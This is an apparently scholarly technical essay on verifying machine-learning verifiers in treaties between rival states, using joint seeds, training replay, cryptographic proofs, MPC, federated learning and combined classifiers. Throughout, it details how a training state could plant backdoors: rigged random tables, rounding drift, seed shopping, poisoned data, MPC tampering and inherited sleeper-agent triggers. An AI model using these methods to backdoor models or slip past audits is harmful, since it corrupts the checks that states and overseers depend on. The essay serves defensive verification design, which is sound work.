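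A state that fears backdoors should therefore try to negotiate verification questions that can be answered without a learned model. This is much easier for counting or matching warheads than for judging what a laboratory intends to do.

### Confirming which weights are running

If a treaty does use a learned model, both states need to know that the machine is running the weights they accepted. They can start with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Each state computes the hash of the agreed weights on its own computer, and they write it into the treaty. With a sound 256-bit hash, the state that trained the model would need about 2^128 attempts to produce an honest file and a backdoored one with the same hash.

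The hash proves little if the inspection machine computes it, because a rigged machine can display the correct hash while running other weights. It could also store the agreed weights and compute the hash from them. It is safer to keep the weights on a removable memory chip that each side can read on its own equipment before and after the inspection. Even then, the processor might run other weights hidden elsewhere in the machine instead of those on the chip.

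A stronger check is to run the model on two machines, one built by each state from chips it trusts. Both get the same readings, and each lights a lamp to show its verdict. If the host rigs its machine to change the verdict, the lamps will disagree. Computers with different chips may round decimal numbers differently, so the states should convert the weights to whole numbers before they examine the model. Every correct machine will then give the same result. The sensor still needs its own checks, since false readings would make both machines give the same wrong verdict.

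The inspector's machine would have access to the host's secrets. To protect them, the host could keep the machine in a shielded room, allow nothing out except the lamp signal, and destroy the machine after the inspection so that what it had recorded would matter less. Secrets could still leak through radio signals or the timing of the lamp, and the inspector would have to make sure that the host did not tamper with the machine in that room. Seals alone would be weak protection against tampering if, as Vavrek and colleagues assume, a state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

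Checking the machine is simpler when the verifier reads documents the relying state already holds, such as its rival's declarations, because that state can run the agreed weights at home on its own chips. A small classifier for secret sensor readings could run on paired machines or on very simple processors. A large model that judges secret material, such as a laboratory's internal records, is harder to check because it needs modern chips, which neither state can fully inspect, and the host will not let the records leave the building. Trusted data centres for training face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

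## Proving that the agreed training run was carried out

A hash can show that a machine holds the agreed weights, but not how the training state produced them. If the two states agree on a training run in advance, and the relying state can check afterwards that this run produced the network, then the training state can't edit the weights or attach a signature check.

For this to work, the states have to fix everything that affects the result, including every example and its label, the architecture, the training program and its settings, and the rule for when to stop. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds details that affect rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions and how the chips share the work.

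The *training transcript* records all this, along with the random seed and the intermediate weights (checkpoints). It also needs the running averages that most training programs carry from step to step, because nobody could resume the run from a checkpoint without them. At a typical 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint takes up about 400 kilobytes for a network with 33,000 weights and 156 gigabytes for a language model with 13 billion. The state doing the training can keep the checkpoints and send only their hashes as the run proceeds, which stops it from rewriting them later.

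### Drawing a seed together

If one state picked the seed, it could try many and keep the one it liked. Manuel Blum described a way around this in 1981, as a method for two people to toss a coin by telephone. Suppose states A and B want a random number from 0 to 99:

1. A picks 38, attaches a long random string, and sends B a hash of the two together.
2. B picks 91 and sends it openly.
3. A reveals 38 and the string, and B checks that they match the hash.
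4. Both add the numbers and keep the last two digits of 129, which gives 29.

B can't adapt its number to A's, because the hash hides the 38. Without the long string, B could hash all 100 numbers and see which one matched. A can't change its number after seeing B's, because it would need a second number with the same hash. So the result is random as long as either state chose at random. For a joint seed, each state would pick 256 bits, and the states would combine the two sets bit by bit.

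A has an advantage because it learns the result before B does. If A wants an even number and the result is 29, it can claim a technical fault, refuse to reveal its number and ask to start again. An honest toss gives an even number half the time, but if A can refuse once, its chance rises to ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no exchange of messages removes this advantage completely. A protocol with r rounds of messages leaves a bias of at least some constant divided by r.

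Refusing gives a state only a small advantage when the result it wants is rare. If a seed has some property with probability p, a state that can refuse k times gets that property with probability at most (k + 1)p. Ten refusals can raise a chance of one in a billion to eleven in a billion. The states could also treat a refusal as a breach, or give a third state sealed copies of both numbers to open if either side backs out. The third state would have to keep the copies sealed until then.

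### What the joint seed prevents

The cosine and collision backdoors both require the trainer to build the random layer around a secret. If the layer is instead generated from a joint seed that neither state controls, the relying state can recompute the layer and compare it bit by bit with the one in the delivered network. Training never changes that layer, so this check works on the finished network without repeating the run.

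Even a state that chose the seed by itself could hardly plant the cosine backdoor. Suppose the network has 1,000 features, and each has a one in ten chance of lying close enough to a pancake for a given key. Each seed would then work with probability 10^(−1000), and there are only about 10^77 seeds of 256 bits. The attacker has to choose the random numbers directly, so deriving them from a short seed by a fixed rule is enough to block the attack.

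The joint seed matters more against a state that would train many networks and pick the one whose errors suit it. Networks trained from different seeds can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different items. Suppose the average network misses 5% of decoys of a certain design, and this rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A state that trained 100 networks and delivered the one worst at catching that design would get a miss rate of about 10%. If it planned to use only one decoy, and one seed in 20 produced a network that missed it, about 20 attempts would be enough. Examiners would find no backdoor because there wouldn't be one, and the transcript of the chosen run would be genuine.

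The states should therefore freeze the data and code, then draw the seed once and accept the resulting network if it passes an accuracy test they have already agreed on. After a power cut, they should restart with the same seed. If the network fails the test and they draw another seed, both states should know how many seeds have been drawn.

Every random choice has to come from the joint seed, which can conflict with secrecy. *GPM* (2025) uses the pancakes to plant backdoors in differential privacy, a technique that hides individual records by adding random noise. A training state might want such noise to protect data about its warheads. The relying state can calculate and subtract any noise that comes from the joint seed, but noise from another source could contain a backdoor.

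### Dual EC and the choice of constants

A computer needs a generator to turn a 256-bit seed into millions of random numbers, and a rigged generator could undo the joint seed. The best-known suspect is Dual EC, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that are easy to multiply by a whole number but infeasible to divide. If s is the generator's secret state, it outputs most of the digits of R = sQ and computes its next state from sP. Now suppose someone knows a number d with P = dQ. Then

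sP = s(dQ) = d(sQ) = dR

so that person can get the next state from the output and predict everything that follows. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but this only means trying about 65,000 possibilities.

The standard gave values for P and Q without showing how they were chosen. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that whoever picked them could know d. In 2013, The New York Times reported that memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the US National Security Agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. In 2015, the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's value of Q. The evidence strongly suggests that the agency knows d, but nobody outside the agency has seen the number.

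The risk for two states with a joint seed is that constants in the program give the random numbers a hidden structure. Prediction is not a concern, because both states can compute all the numbers anyway. Suppose the training state proposes a program that contains a table of 10,000 lists of supposedly normal random numbers. To make the weights for each feature, the program uses the seed to pick three lists, adds them and divides by √3. If the lists came from pancakes, the product of each with the key is close to a whole number plus ½, and so is the product of the sum of any three, because three halves make 1½. Every seed would then give a network with the cosine backdoor, with a key √3 times the original. Recognising the rigged table would mean solving the lattice problem.

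The states can avoid this by using a generator without unexplained constants, such as one that hashes the seed together with a counter. They could also run an American cipher, AES, and a Chinese one, SM4, with separate keys derived from the seed, and combine the two outputs bit by bit, which gives a result as good as the better of the two.

### Repeating the run

The relying state can check the run most directly by repeating it and comparing the final weights. If the weights match exactly, the declared data, code and seed produced the network.

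Rerunning the training takes as much computation as the original run, which is no obstacle for a small network. Training 33,000 weights on 100,000 items, with 100 passes through the data, takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, or less than a minute on a laptop. The 13-billion-parameter language model from the poisoning experiments took about 2 × 10^22 operations. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need 590 days for that, and 1,000 such chips would need 14 hours. The relying state also has to see all the training data, and its rival may refuse to allow that.

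Repeating a training run exactly is hard because different types of chip produce different rounding errors. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added affects the last digits of the sum, and different types of chip split up large sums in different ways. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) show in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that networks trained with the same seed and software on three types of chip differed.

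Srivastava and colleagues compute at a higher precision than the network needs and round after each step, which usually removes the differences between chips' results. Occasionally two chips get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and the auditor copies those choices. This method produced identical weights on all three types of chip, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

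A dishonest trainer could exploit the record of rounding choices by entering false ones. An auditor should therefore copy a recorded choice only where the value the auditor computes is so close to the rounding boundary that a chip running the agreed training could have rounded it either way.

### Finding the step where two runs part

If the weights don't match, each state will accuse the other of running the program wrongly. Srivastava and colleagues settle this dispute with a *Merkle tree*, in which a computer hashes the checkpoints, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains at the top. If the top hashes differ, the parties work down the tree, following a branch where their hashes differ. With 10,000 checkpoints, they need about 14 comparisons to find two neighbouring checkpoints where the runs agree on the first and differ on the second. A judge then repeats only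 the training between those two checkpoints. A trainer that refuses to show part of its tree fails the audit.

The method is called "optimistic" because nobody does the extra work unless someone suspects a fault. Rival states would suspect one from the start, so the relying state would always repeat the run. The procedure would then help mainly by giving a third state something small to judge.

*Verde* (2025) narrows a dispute further, to a single operation within one training step. Its software makes different chips add numbers in the same order, so the parties don't need to exchange rounding choices. The total computation is at least twice that of the original run, because two parties carry it out, but less than ten times.

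### Could a backdoor hide in the rounding?

The alternative to exact matching is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on theoretical limits and measured rounding errors, and reports that this withstood the attacks it was tested against. This approach lets the chips run at their normal speed, whereas forcing them to agree exactly can slow them down.

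A tolerance is riskier in training than in a single verdict, because small errors can add up over many steps. Suppose the relying state accepts a difference of one part in ten million in each weight at each step. Ordinary rounding errors partly cancel, so after 100,000 steps they amount to about 0.003% of a weight. But if the state doing the training pushed every error in the same direction, it could move each weight by 1%. The relying state would never see this total change if it started its check of each stretch of the run from the other state's own checkpoints.

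A 1% shift in each weight could matter if the shifts followed a secret pattern. In a unit with 1,024 inputs of typical size 1 and weights of about 1/32, shifts whose signs match the trigger's input values would change the unit's weighted sum by about a third of its usual spread when the trigger is present, but by only about a hundredth on ordinary examples. Training would hardly correct such shifts, because they barely affect ordinary examples. It is unclear whether this is enough for a reliable backdoor, but it is a good reason to insist on exact matching, or at least to limit the total drift over the run.

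Rounding differences can also hide a backdoor from an examiner who tests the network on a different computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes units that detect the precision or order of a calculation. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A chip that adds 1 then subtracts the large number gets 0, while a chip that subtracts first gets 1. A network with such a unit could give correct verdicts on one machine and false ones on another. The agreed training run would not produce this unit, so an exact replay would rule it out unless the agreed design included it.

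### Checking part of the run

For a large model, the relying state may only be able to repeat some stretches. The training state sends hashes of all its checkpoints, the relying state picks stretches at random, and the training state supplies the checkpoints at either end. If the run has N stretches, the training state has altered k of them, and the relying state checks n, the chance of catching at least one is about

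1 − (1 − k/N)^n

Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of the record, and that 3,000 checks have the same chance of finding one that affects 0.1%. These figures hold for a record of any length.

These figures are reassuring if the cheating has to be large, such as a secret training run. They are much less reassuring for a backdoor, which the training state might install in one stretch by replacing the honest weights with edited ones. Checking n of N stretches gives an n/N chance of catching the altered one, so checking 300 of 10,000 would catch it only 3% of the time. The relying state would have to check 9,500 for a 95% chance.

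Proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, relied on checks of this kind and accepted small differences in the weights. According to Srivastava and colleagues, later work showed that a trainer could exploit those differences to forge a proof. A trainer could also combine records from different runs, since a random sample would probably miss the points where they were joined.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stricter version called *proof-of-training-data*. The starting weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random, which defeats attacks that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. The verifier also checks every stretch of training for sudden jumps in the weights and for signs that the model has briefly memorised the examples it just saw. Baker, Kulp and colleagues call these defences powerful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), but warn that they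 rest on rules of thumb and have had little testing. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

The memorisation check is weak against poisoning, because a model that has memorised all the declared examples may also have been trained on undeclared ones. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the check could not reliably detect added data.

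Their own system, released in September 2026, records every update. A program running alongside the training takes fingerprints of the data, weights and running averages before and after each update, and links the records in a chain of hashes. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates. The trainer learns which ones only after committing to the result, and an abandoned run counts as a failure, so the trainer can't keep restarting until the sample misses any cheating. The resulting certificate lets others check whether a given example was used in training, without revealing the rest of the data.

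The chance of detection depends on how many updates the trainer altered. If each update has a 1% chance of being repeated, and repeating an altered update always exposes it, then 250 poisoned documents spread across 250 updates would escape detection with probability 0.99^250, or about 8%. Ten altered updates would escape about 90% of the time, and a single altered update would escape 99% of the time.

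The formal proof leaves open an even better way to hide a change. The fingerprint measures each weight matrix only along certain directions, so a trainer could design a change that it doesn't detect. Any such change must alter more weights in a row of the matrix than there are directions, but the proof relies only on comparing one randomly chosen weight in each repeated update. With 20 directions and two billion weights, that comparison would catch a change to 21 weights only about once in 100 million times. In experiments, however, the fingerprint detected every attempt to use optimisation to hide a change from it, though these results don't show whether a state with more time and expertise would also fail.

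The system's greater weakness for a treaty is that the program making the record runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. That may be reasonable for the researchers they built the system for, who compete for places on a leaderboard, but a national intelligence agency could probably forge it. A relying state could still use the hashes but repeat some of the updates itself, choosing which ones after it has received all the hashes. It would then need access to the data and weights for those updates.

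### Cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the training state could show that it followed the agreed program without revealing the data or the weights. The relying state would check the proof on its own computer, so it wouldn't need to trust its rival's machine. Forging any step would require breaking the cryptography behind the proof, so the guarantee covers every step and not just a sample of them.

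The main drawback is the time it takes to produce the proof. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs to VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 examples would take about 95 days. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that needs less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. With that system, a pass through the same 100,000 examples in batches of 16 would take under two hours, so cryptographic proofs may already be practical for a small verifier model.

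Zero-knowledge proofs are still far from practical for large training runs. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Proving this for 260 billion training tokens would take that chip about 3,200 years, and training involves more computation than processing the text. These proofs also work with whole numbers, so reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside one remains an open problem. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in a 2026 paper that zero-knowledge verification of the largest training runs is possible, but Liu and Sharma describe the paper as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

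| Method | Largest model in the tests above | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay with recorded rounding | 117 million parameters | The whole run again, at higher precision |
| Fingerprints and 1% repetition | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Cryptographic proof of each update | 10 million | Just under a second per update |

### Data centres that both states trust

If the training data are secret, the relying state can't repeat the run at home. It needs a place where its own computers can process its rival's data without leaking it, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The relying state would provide, guard and operate the chips, while the training state would supervise the work and control what left the room. The training state might block radio waves with a metal enclosure, search people for storage devices, and limit the cluster's output to an agreed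 number of bits.

Some chips can sign a statement of what they ran, but they may not be a safe substitute for such a room. Srivastava and colleagues note that users lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state.

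Cankaya recommends comparing results, as with the paired inspection machines, instead of relying on chips that both sides trust. The training state, the relying state and a third party would each have a small cluster in a sealed room on the training state's premises, possibly just three server racks in all. Each would repeat the same stretch of the run, and no result would leave the room unless all three agreed. A state whose fast chips might be compromised could control them with a much simpler computer of its own, which would give them the inputs but not the claimed result, so they couldn't copy the expected answer. The protection would be weaker if the same manufacturer had put the same hidden flaw in both the training chips and the checking chips.

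The relying state's machine could still leak information from the room by deliberately giving a wrong result. Each such disagreement reveals one bit, so the states would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. Cankaya considers even a few leaked bits potentially serious when the machines handle model weights and training data.

Estimates of how soon such a facility could exist are vague. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the projects that must start early. They expect most verification methods to need years of research. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, list small trusted clusters among the things states still have to build. They warn that it will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Cankaya's draft sets a design requirement that states be able to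 deploy the system within weeks or months, using parts already on the market, but it does not forecast that they could. It also leaves open how to install the equipment securely and how to supply it with power. States that expect to need a large facility should probably allow years for it.

A verifier model for sensor readings might need much less. If the whole run takes a minute on a laptop, the trusted data centre can be a locked room with one ordinary computer from each state. The states could also avoid the rounding problem by using whole numbers or a fixed order of addition, although this would slow the calculation down.

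### When one side chose the method or the data

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a proof of execution doesn't help if the trainer also chose the training method or the data. The program with the rigged table would pass every check described here, from full replay to a zero-knowledge proof, because the state doing the training would have run what both sides agreed. Liu and Sharma limit the size of the training program so that a trainer can't hide a large dataset in the code, but a backdoor key of 100 numbers is small enough to fit within such a limit.

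Training a document verifier from scratch is expensive, so the states might fine-tune a language model that one of them already owns. That model's weights would be an even larger unexplained constant. Liu and Sharma exclude the starting weights from their guarantee for this reason, and the joint seed doesn't cover them either. If the original model has a backdoor that survives further training, as the sleeper agents' backdoors did, the fine-tuned model may inherit it. The relying state would need a transcript going back to the original model's random initial weights.

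Poisoned examples would pass every check as well, since a replay uses the same data.

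## Joint training arrangements compared

A replay can confirm that a training run followed the agreed program, but someone still has to supply the examples, the program and the starting weights. Two rival states could divide this work in seven main ways. Suppose that they want the small classifier from the running example, which misses 5% of violations and flags 2% of compliant items, and that each expects the other to cheat if it can.

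### One state trains and the other replays

The states agree on public data, code and settings, generate a random seed together, and let one of them train the network. The other repeats the run and compares the weights. If they match, the state that trained the network can't have edited the weights, attached a signature check or rigged the random numbers, as long as the code contains no unexplained constants. For a small network it hardly matters who trains, because both states can run the training on the same afternoon and exchange hashes of the weights.

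The training recipe also has to cover failed runs. In the warhead scheme by Lyu and colleagues, if the network fails its final test, the states readjust its starting parameters and train it again. The scheme doesn't limit the number of attempts or specify which state makes the adjustment. A state that controlled this step could retrain the network until its errors favored that state.

Replay requires giving up a lot of secrecy. The relying state has to see every training example, and both states end up with the weights, so each can test its decoys at home. Even without a backdoor, a state that simulated 60 decoy designs could expect about three to pass. The states could make this harder by training the network only after the host has sealed and numbered its items. Training takes less than a minute, so they could draw a new seed at the start of each inspection. The host could then test its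 decoys beforehand only on networks trained from other seeds. However, some decoys would probably fool most networks trained on the same data, and a new seed would not protect against poisoned examples.

### Both states supply examples

If both states contribute to the dataset, each can include its own containers and materials and audit the other's share before they draw the seed. They then train and replay as before. Rerunning 600 of a rival's 50,000 simulations would probably expose a crude attack with 250 false labels, but rerunning all of them would be safer. The states could also submit only descriptions of items and let an agreed program compute the readings and labels, so that neither state could supply a false label.

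A state can mislead a network even with correct labels. It could submit 500 compliant items in containers with an unusual weld, and no violations in such containers, and the network might learn that the weld means "compliant". To prevent this, the states could submit containers and contents as separate lists and use the joint seed to pair them, so that containers with the weld are as likely to hold violations as any others. A misleading pattern in the contents would be harder to remove.

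If a false verdict comes to light, the states will want to know whose examples caused it. *UTrace* (2024) covers this kind of forensics for models trained on several owners' private data. With only two contributors and training that can be replayed exactly, the relying state can retrain the network from the same seed without its rival's share of the data and check whether the false verdict disappears. This would narrow the search, but it isn't conclusive, because the new network will also have had less training data on the rival's containers.

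Auditing requires each state to show its data, which may be impossible for real warheads. Lyu and colleagues tested their network on further warhead designs and on loose pieces of material, but could not publish the details. A nuclear state is unlikely to show a rival details that its own designers can't publish. The states could train on simplified public designs, but the network might then make more errors on real weapons.

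### Computing on data that neither state reveals

*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to each other. Many versions work by splitting every number into random shares. Suppose state A has a reading of 42 and state B has one of 15, and they want the sum, keeping only the last two digits at each step:

1. A picks a random number, 77, and sends B 65, because 77 + 65 = 142, which ends in 42.
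2. B keeps 80 and sends A 35, because 80 + 35 = 115, which ends in 15.
3. A adds its two shares, 77 and 35, and gets 12. B adds 65 and 80 and gets 45.
4. They reveal these results and add them. The answer is 57, the sum of 42 and 15.

Neither state learns anything from the share it receives, because the share is a random number. Each multiplication requires the states to exchange extra messages, and training a network takes an enormous number of multiplications.

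The calculation is correct only if both states follow the rules. In the example, B could add 10 to its result in step 3, and A would accept 67 as the sum. A protocol with *passive security* protects the data but assumes that all participants follow the rules. A protocol with *active security* also protects against participants who break them, but it needs more computation and communication.

A participant in passively secure joint training can cheat without being caught, as Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*. This undercuts the argument, made by some designers, that passive security is enough for companies because a company caught cheating would lose its reputation. In the paper's simulations, one dishonest participant planted backdoors by tampering with the calculation, without seeing the data or the weights.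 In simple linear models, the backdoors worked almost every time, and accuracy fell by at most 2.3% on average. In small neural networks, they also worked very reliably, and accuracy fell by no more than 4%. A relying state that checked only the finished network's accuracy could easily miss a loss of that size.

Tampering can also expose the other side's secrets. On one dataset, Jagielski and colleagues could identify 3% of the training examples in an honestly trained model while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 examples that weren't used in training. After tampering, they could identify 76%. In another attack, they recovered training images almost perfectly from the finished weights. That attack ruined the model, so everyone would notice, but a state might accept being caught if it obtained a picture of its rival's warhead. Two rival states therefore need active security.

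Even with active security, MPC does not prevent poisoned examples, and it makes them harder to find because nobody can read the data. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) trained models on data from 20 owners, one of them malicious. The malicious owner's backdoor worked 100% of the time, and ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal it. In a treaty between two states, a malicious owner would supply half the data. The states could agree to open a random sample before training, but if the examples came from real weapons, opening even 600 of 50,000 might reveal too much.

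MPC's advantage over replay is that the weights can stay split between the two states after training. Neither state could then test its decoys on the model on its own, because each verdict would need both states' computers. The states also couldn't examine the weights, but the protocol would already have ensured that the weights came from the agreed run.

### What encrypted computation costs

Most published measurements cover running a finished network, not training one. *SSNet* (2024), a three-party system, was hundreds of times slower than ordinary computation. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports an overhead of about 50 to 200 times with a common MPC library, excluding network delay. A modern chip runs a classifier with 33,000 weights in a tiny fraction of a second, so even a 200-fold slowdown would not matter much.

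If training slowed down by the same factor of 200, a one-minute run would take a little over three hours. The 13-billion-parameter language model that 1,000 chips could train in 14 hours would take nearly four months on the same chips. Active security and communication would add to both times. MPC therefore looks feasible for a small classifier but very slow for a large language model.

*Homomorphic encryption*, a related method, lets one party calculate with encrypted numbers while only the holder of the decryption key can read the result. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network on 4,800 encrypted pictures of handwritten digits. Ten passes through the pictures took about 49 minutes on a graphics processor. The network was 90.35% accurate, compared with 90.41% for a copy trained without encryption.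 If each example took the same time, 100 passes through 100,000 items would take about a week.

Encryption hides the data from the state that does the training, but it doesn't prove that the state ran the agreed program. A third state might be able to check the program by repeating the encrypted calculation without seeing the data. Mihara found that an ordinary processor and a graphics processor produced exactly the same weights after 100 updates, which suggests that exact replay is possible, but did not check whether the weights still matched after the full run of 1,000 updates.

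### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, each participant keeps its data on its own machines. It trains the current network on that data for a while and sends the resulting changes in the weights, called an update, to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the network and starts another round. This avoids most of the extra computation that encrypted training requires.

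It protects secrets less well than it seems to. For a simple linear model, the update from one example is proportional to

(p − y) · x

where x is the list of readings, y is the correct label (0 or 1) and p is the model's prediction. Everything except x is a single number, so anyone who sees the update sees the readings up to a scale factor. Jagielski and colleagues note that the first layer of a neural network has the same property. Averaging over many examples blurs the picture, and the states could combine their updates under MPC so that neither sees the other's, but they would then pay part of its cost again.

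A dishonest participant also doesn't need to poison any data, because it can send whatever update it likes. Earlier research that Jagielski and colleagues cite found this very effective, partly because the attacker knows the network's current weights. With two participants, the network changes by the average of two updates, u₁ and u₂. A state that sees its rival's update u₂ first can produce any change v by sending

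u₁ = 2v − u₂

In federated learning, the two states can exchange hashes of their updates before revealing them, so that neither can base its update on the other's. Each could still send a harmful update. When hundreds of phones or hospitals take part, the coordinator can discard updates that look very different from the rest, but with only two states, a difference between the updates doesn't show which state is dishonest. A state that wants to cheat therefore has about as much freedom as if it trained the network alone.

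### Training in turns

The states could also pass a network back and forth, each training it on secret data before handing it over. This takes little computation and no special cryptography, but the last state to train has a decisive advantage because nobody trains the network afterwards. It can attach a signature check to the finished network, edit the weights, or undo its rival's corrections.

Tossing a coin to decide which state trains the network last wouldn't help much, because each state can plant a backdoor on any of its turns. The state that trains last keeps its backdoor, and the other state's may survive too, since further training often fails to remove backdoors. The states could end up with a network that either of them can control.

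Replaying each turn would reveal any edits to the weights, but the states would have to show each other their data, and taking turns would then have no advantage over a single run on pooled data. A better fix is to finish with a step that neither state controls, which could be distilling the final network into a new one using agreed inputs and a joint seed. Both states could replay this step without seeing the secret data. Distillation should remove a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, though perhaps not one with a broad trigger.

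### A third party trains

A neutral state or an international organisation could collect data from both sides and train the network. It could audit each state's data without showing it to the other, which resolves the conflict between secrecy and auditing that affects pooled data and MPC. But both states would have to give the third party their secrets, and they may refuse to do so for warhead designs.

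The third party could also plant its own backdoor, or sell the key to one side. Both states' intelligence services would have a strong reason to recruit the third party's engineers. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats to the integrity of AI systems. In their opening scenario, foreign operatives get into an American AI company by stealing several engineers' login details. A small neutral laboratory would probably be easier to penetrate than a leading AI company.

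Scher and Thiergart suggest staffing a mutually trusted data centre with people who have limited contact with the outside, and estimate that it would take one to six years to develop. The states could also ask two neutral parties to run the same recipe separately and compare the weights. Both parties would then have to collude to edit the weights, but twice as many outsiders would see the secrets.

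If the training data are not secret, the states don't need a third party to train the network. A third party can still add its own random number to the joint seed, hold sealed copies of the data, and rerun a disputed step, none of which gives it control over the network.

### Each state trains its own verifier

Each state could train its own network instead of sharing one. Chaudhari and colleagues use this approach to defend against poisoning. Each data owner trains a model locally, the system discards models that do badly on validation data, and the rest vote on each input. A dishonest owner can corrupt its own model completely but gets only one vote. The method resisted poisoning with as many as nine dishonest owners out of 20, and for one network, training was 39 times faster than with a four-party MPC system. But two states can't form a majority against a cheat, so they need another rule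 for combining their models' outputs.

Suppose the host has 1,000 items, 20 of them violations, and each classifier misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant items, as in the running example. If either classifier can raise an alarm and their errors are independent, a violation escapes only when both miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The false alarm rate is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%, or about 39 of the 980 compliant items.

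Suppose the host has given its own model a backdoor that stops it from flagging any violation carrying a trigger, and puts the trigger on all 20 violations. The relying state's model is unaffected and still catches 95% of them, or 19, so the backdoor achieves almost nothing even if the relying state never finds it.

Each state can also accuse the other at will. The relying state could make its own model flag any of the host's sites it wants to get into. The host would point out that its own model had not flagged the site. The relying state would reply that the host had rigged that model, and the verdicts alone couldn't show who was right.

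If an alarm requires both models to agree, false accusations become very rare. Two honestly trained models would both flag only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of compliant items, and the relying state could not make the host's model flag more. But each state could then veto verdicts on its own items. The host could reduce detection from about 90% to zero by suppressing its own model's alarms.

A neutral state could break the tie with a third model. If an alarm requires two of the three models, no state can clear a violation or make an accusation by itself. With the host's model silenced, the other two would both have to flag a violation to raise an alarm, which they would do 90% of the time. The neutral state would need enough data to train its model, and the model would have to be free of the host's influence.

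| Rule for an alarm | Violations caught, all models honest | Violations caught, host's model silenced | Compliant items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relying state's model counts | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| Either model is enough | 99.75% | 95% | 4% |
| Both models must agree | 90% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Two of three models must agree | 99% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Either model, then a fallback inspection | 99% | 94% | 0.004% |

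If the host has silenced its own model, letting either model raise an alarm is no better than using only the relying state's model, and it doubles the false alarms. The host's model is useful mainly when the host is honest.

### How a fallback inspection changes the result

The last row of the table adds a slower inspection that uses no learned model. Suppose it misses 1% of violations and confirms 0.1% of false alarms. The two models would send it about 58 items, and it would confirm about 19 of the 20 violations even if the host had kept its own model from flagging them. An honest host would face a false accusation about once in 25 rounds, instead of 39 times per round.

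The models would still be useful. If inspectors picked 58 items at random, they would find only one violation on average, and none in about three rounds out of ten.

With a fallback, a state that controls its own model can no longer convict its rival, but it can still demand inspections of sites it wants to spy on. The treaty could limit each state to 30 inspections a round. An honest model flags about 20 of 980 compliant items, give or take four or five, so it would exceed the limit only about once in 100 rounds if the host had no violations. If the host had 20 violations, the model would flag about 39 items, including 19 real violations. Inspecting 30 of the flagged items at random would find about 15 of the violations.

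Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for treaties on AI itself. One country would build a classifier that the other would have to run on the inputs and outputs of its AI systems. The classifier could report only a little information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", and its builder would disguise how it works so that the other country couldn't learn to evade it. A multinational committee, cut off from outside networks, might then examine whatever the classifier flagged. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in one to two years, but warn that checking the flagged material without leaking secrets may be difficult.

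Disguising the classifier raises an old problem for the host, which has to let its rival's secret software process its own secret data. A host can accept this more easily if the software outputs only yes or no and the machine running it never leaves the building. The states could also run the relying state's model under secure multiparty computation (MPC), which hides the weights from the host and the readings from the relying state.

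All these figures assume that the two models make independent errors, which is optimistic for networks that learned from the same physics simulations. If the second model missed half of the violations that the first one misses, together they would miss 2.5%, ten times as many as with independent errors. If they also shared half of their false alarms, the combined false alarm rate would be 3% instead of 4%. The 95% detection rate with a silenced host model would not change, because it depends only on the relying state's model. But a host that can train a good imitation of that model could use the imitation to look for decoys that also fool the original.

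### Starting from an existing model

A document verifier fine-tuned from an existing language model may inherit a backdoor from it, and replaying the fine-tuning would not detect that backdoor. Fine-tuning under MPC or by a neutral third party carries the same risk, because both would start from the same weights.

Training two separate verifiers helps only if they start from different models. If both states fine-tuned the same open-weight model and its backdoor survived, the same trigger could make both verifiers miss a violation. Detection of violations carrying the trigger would then fall from 95% to zero, and the verifiers would show no disagreement. Each state should therefore start from a model it trusts, preferably one its rival did not help make.

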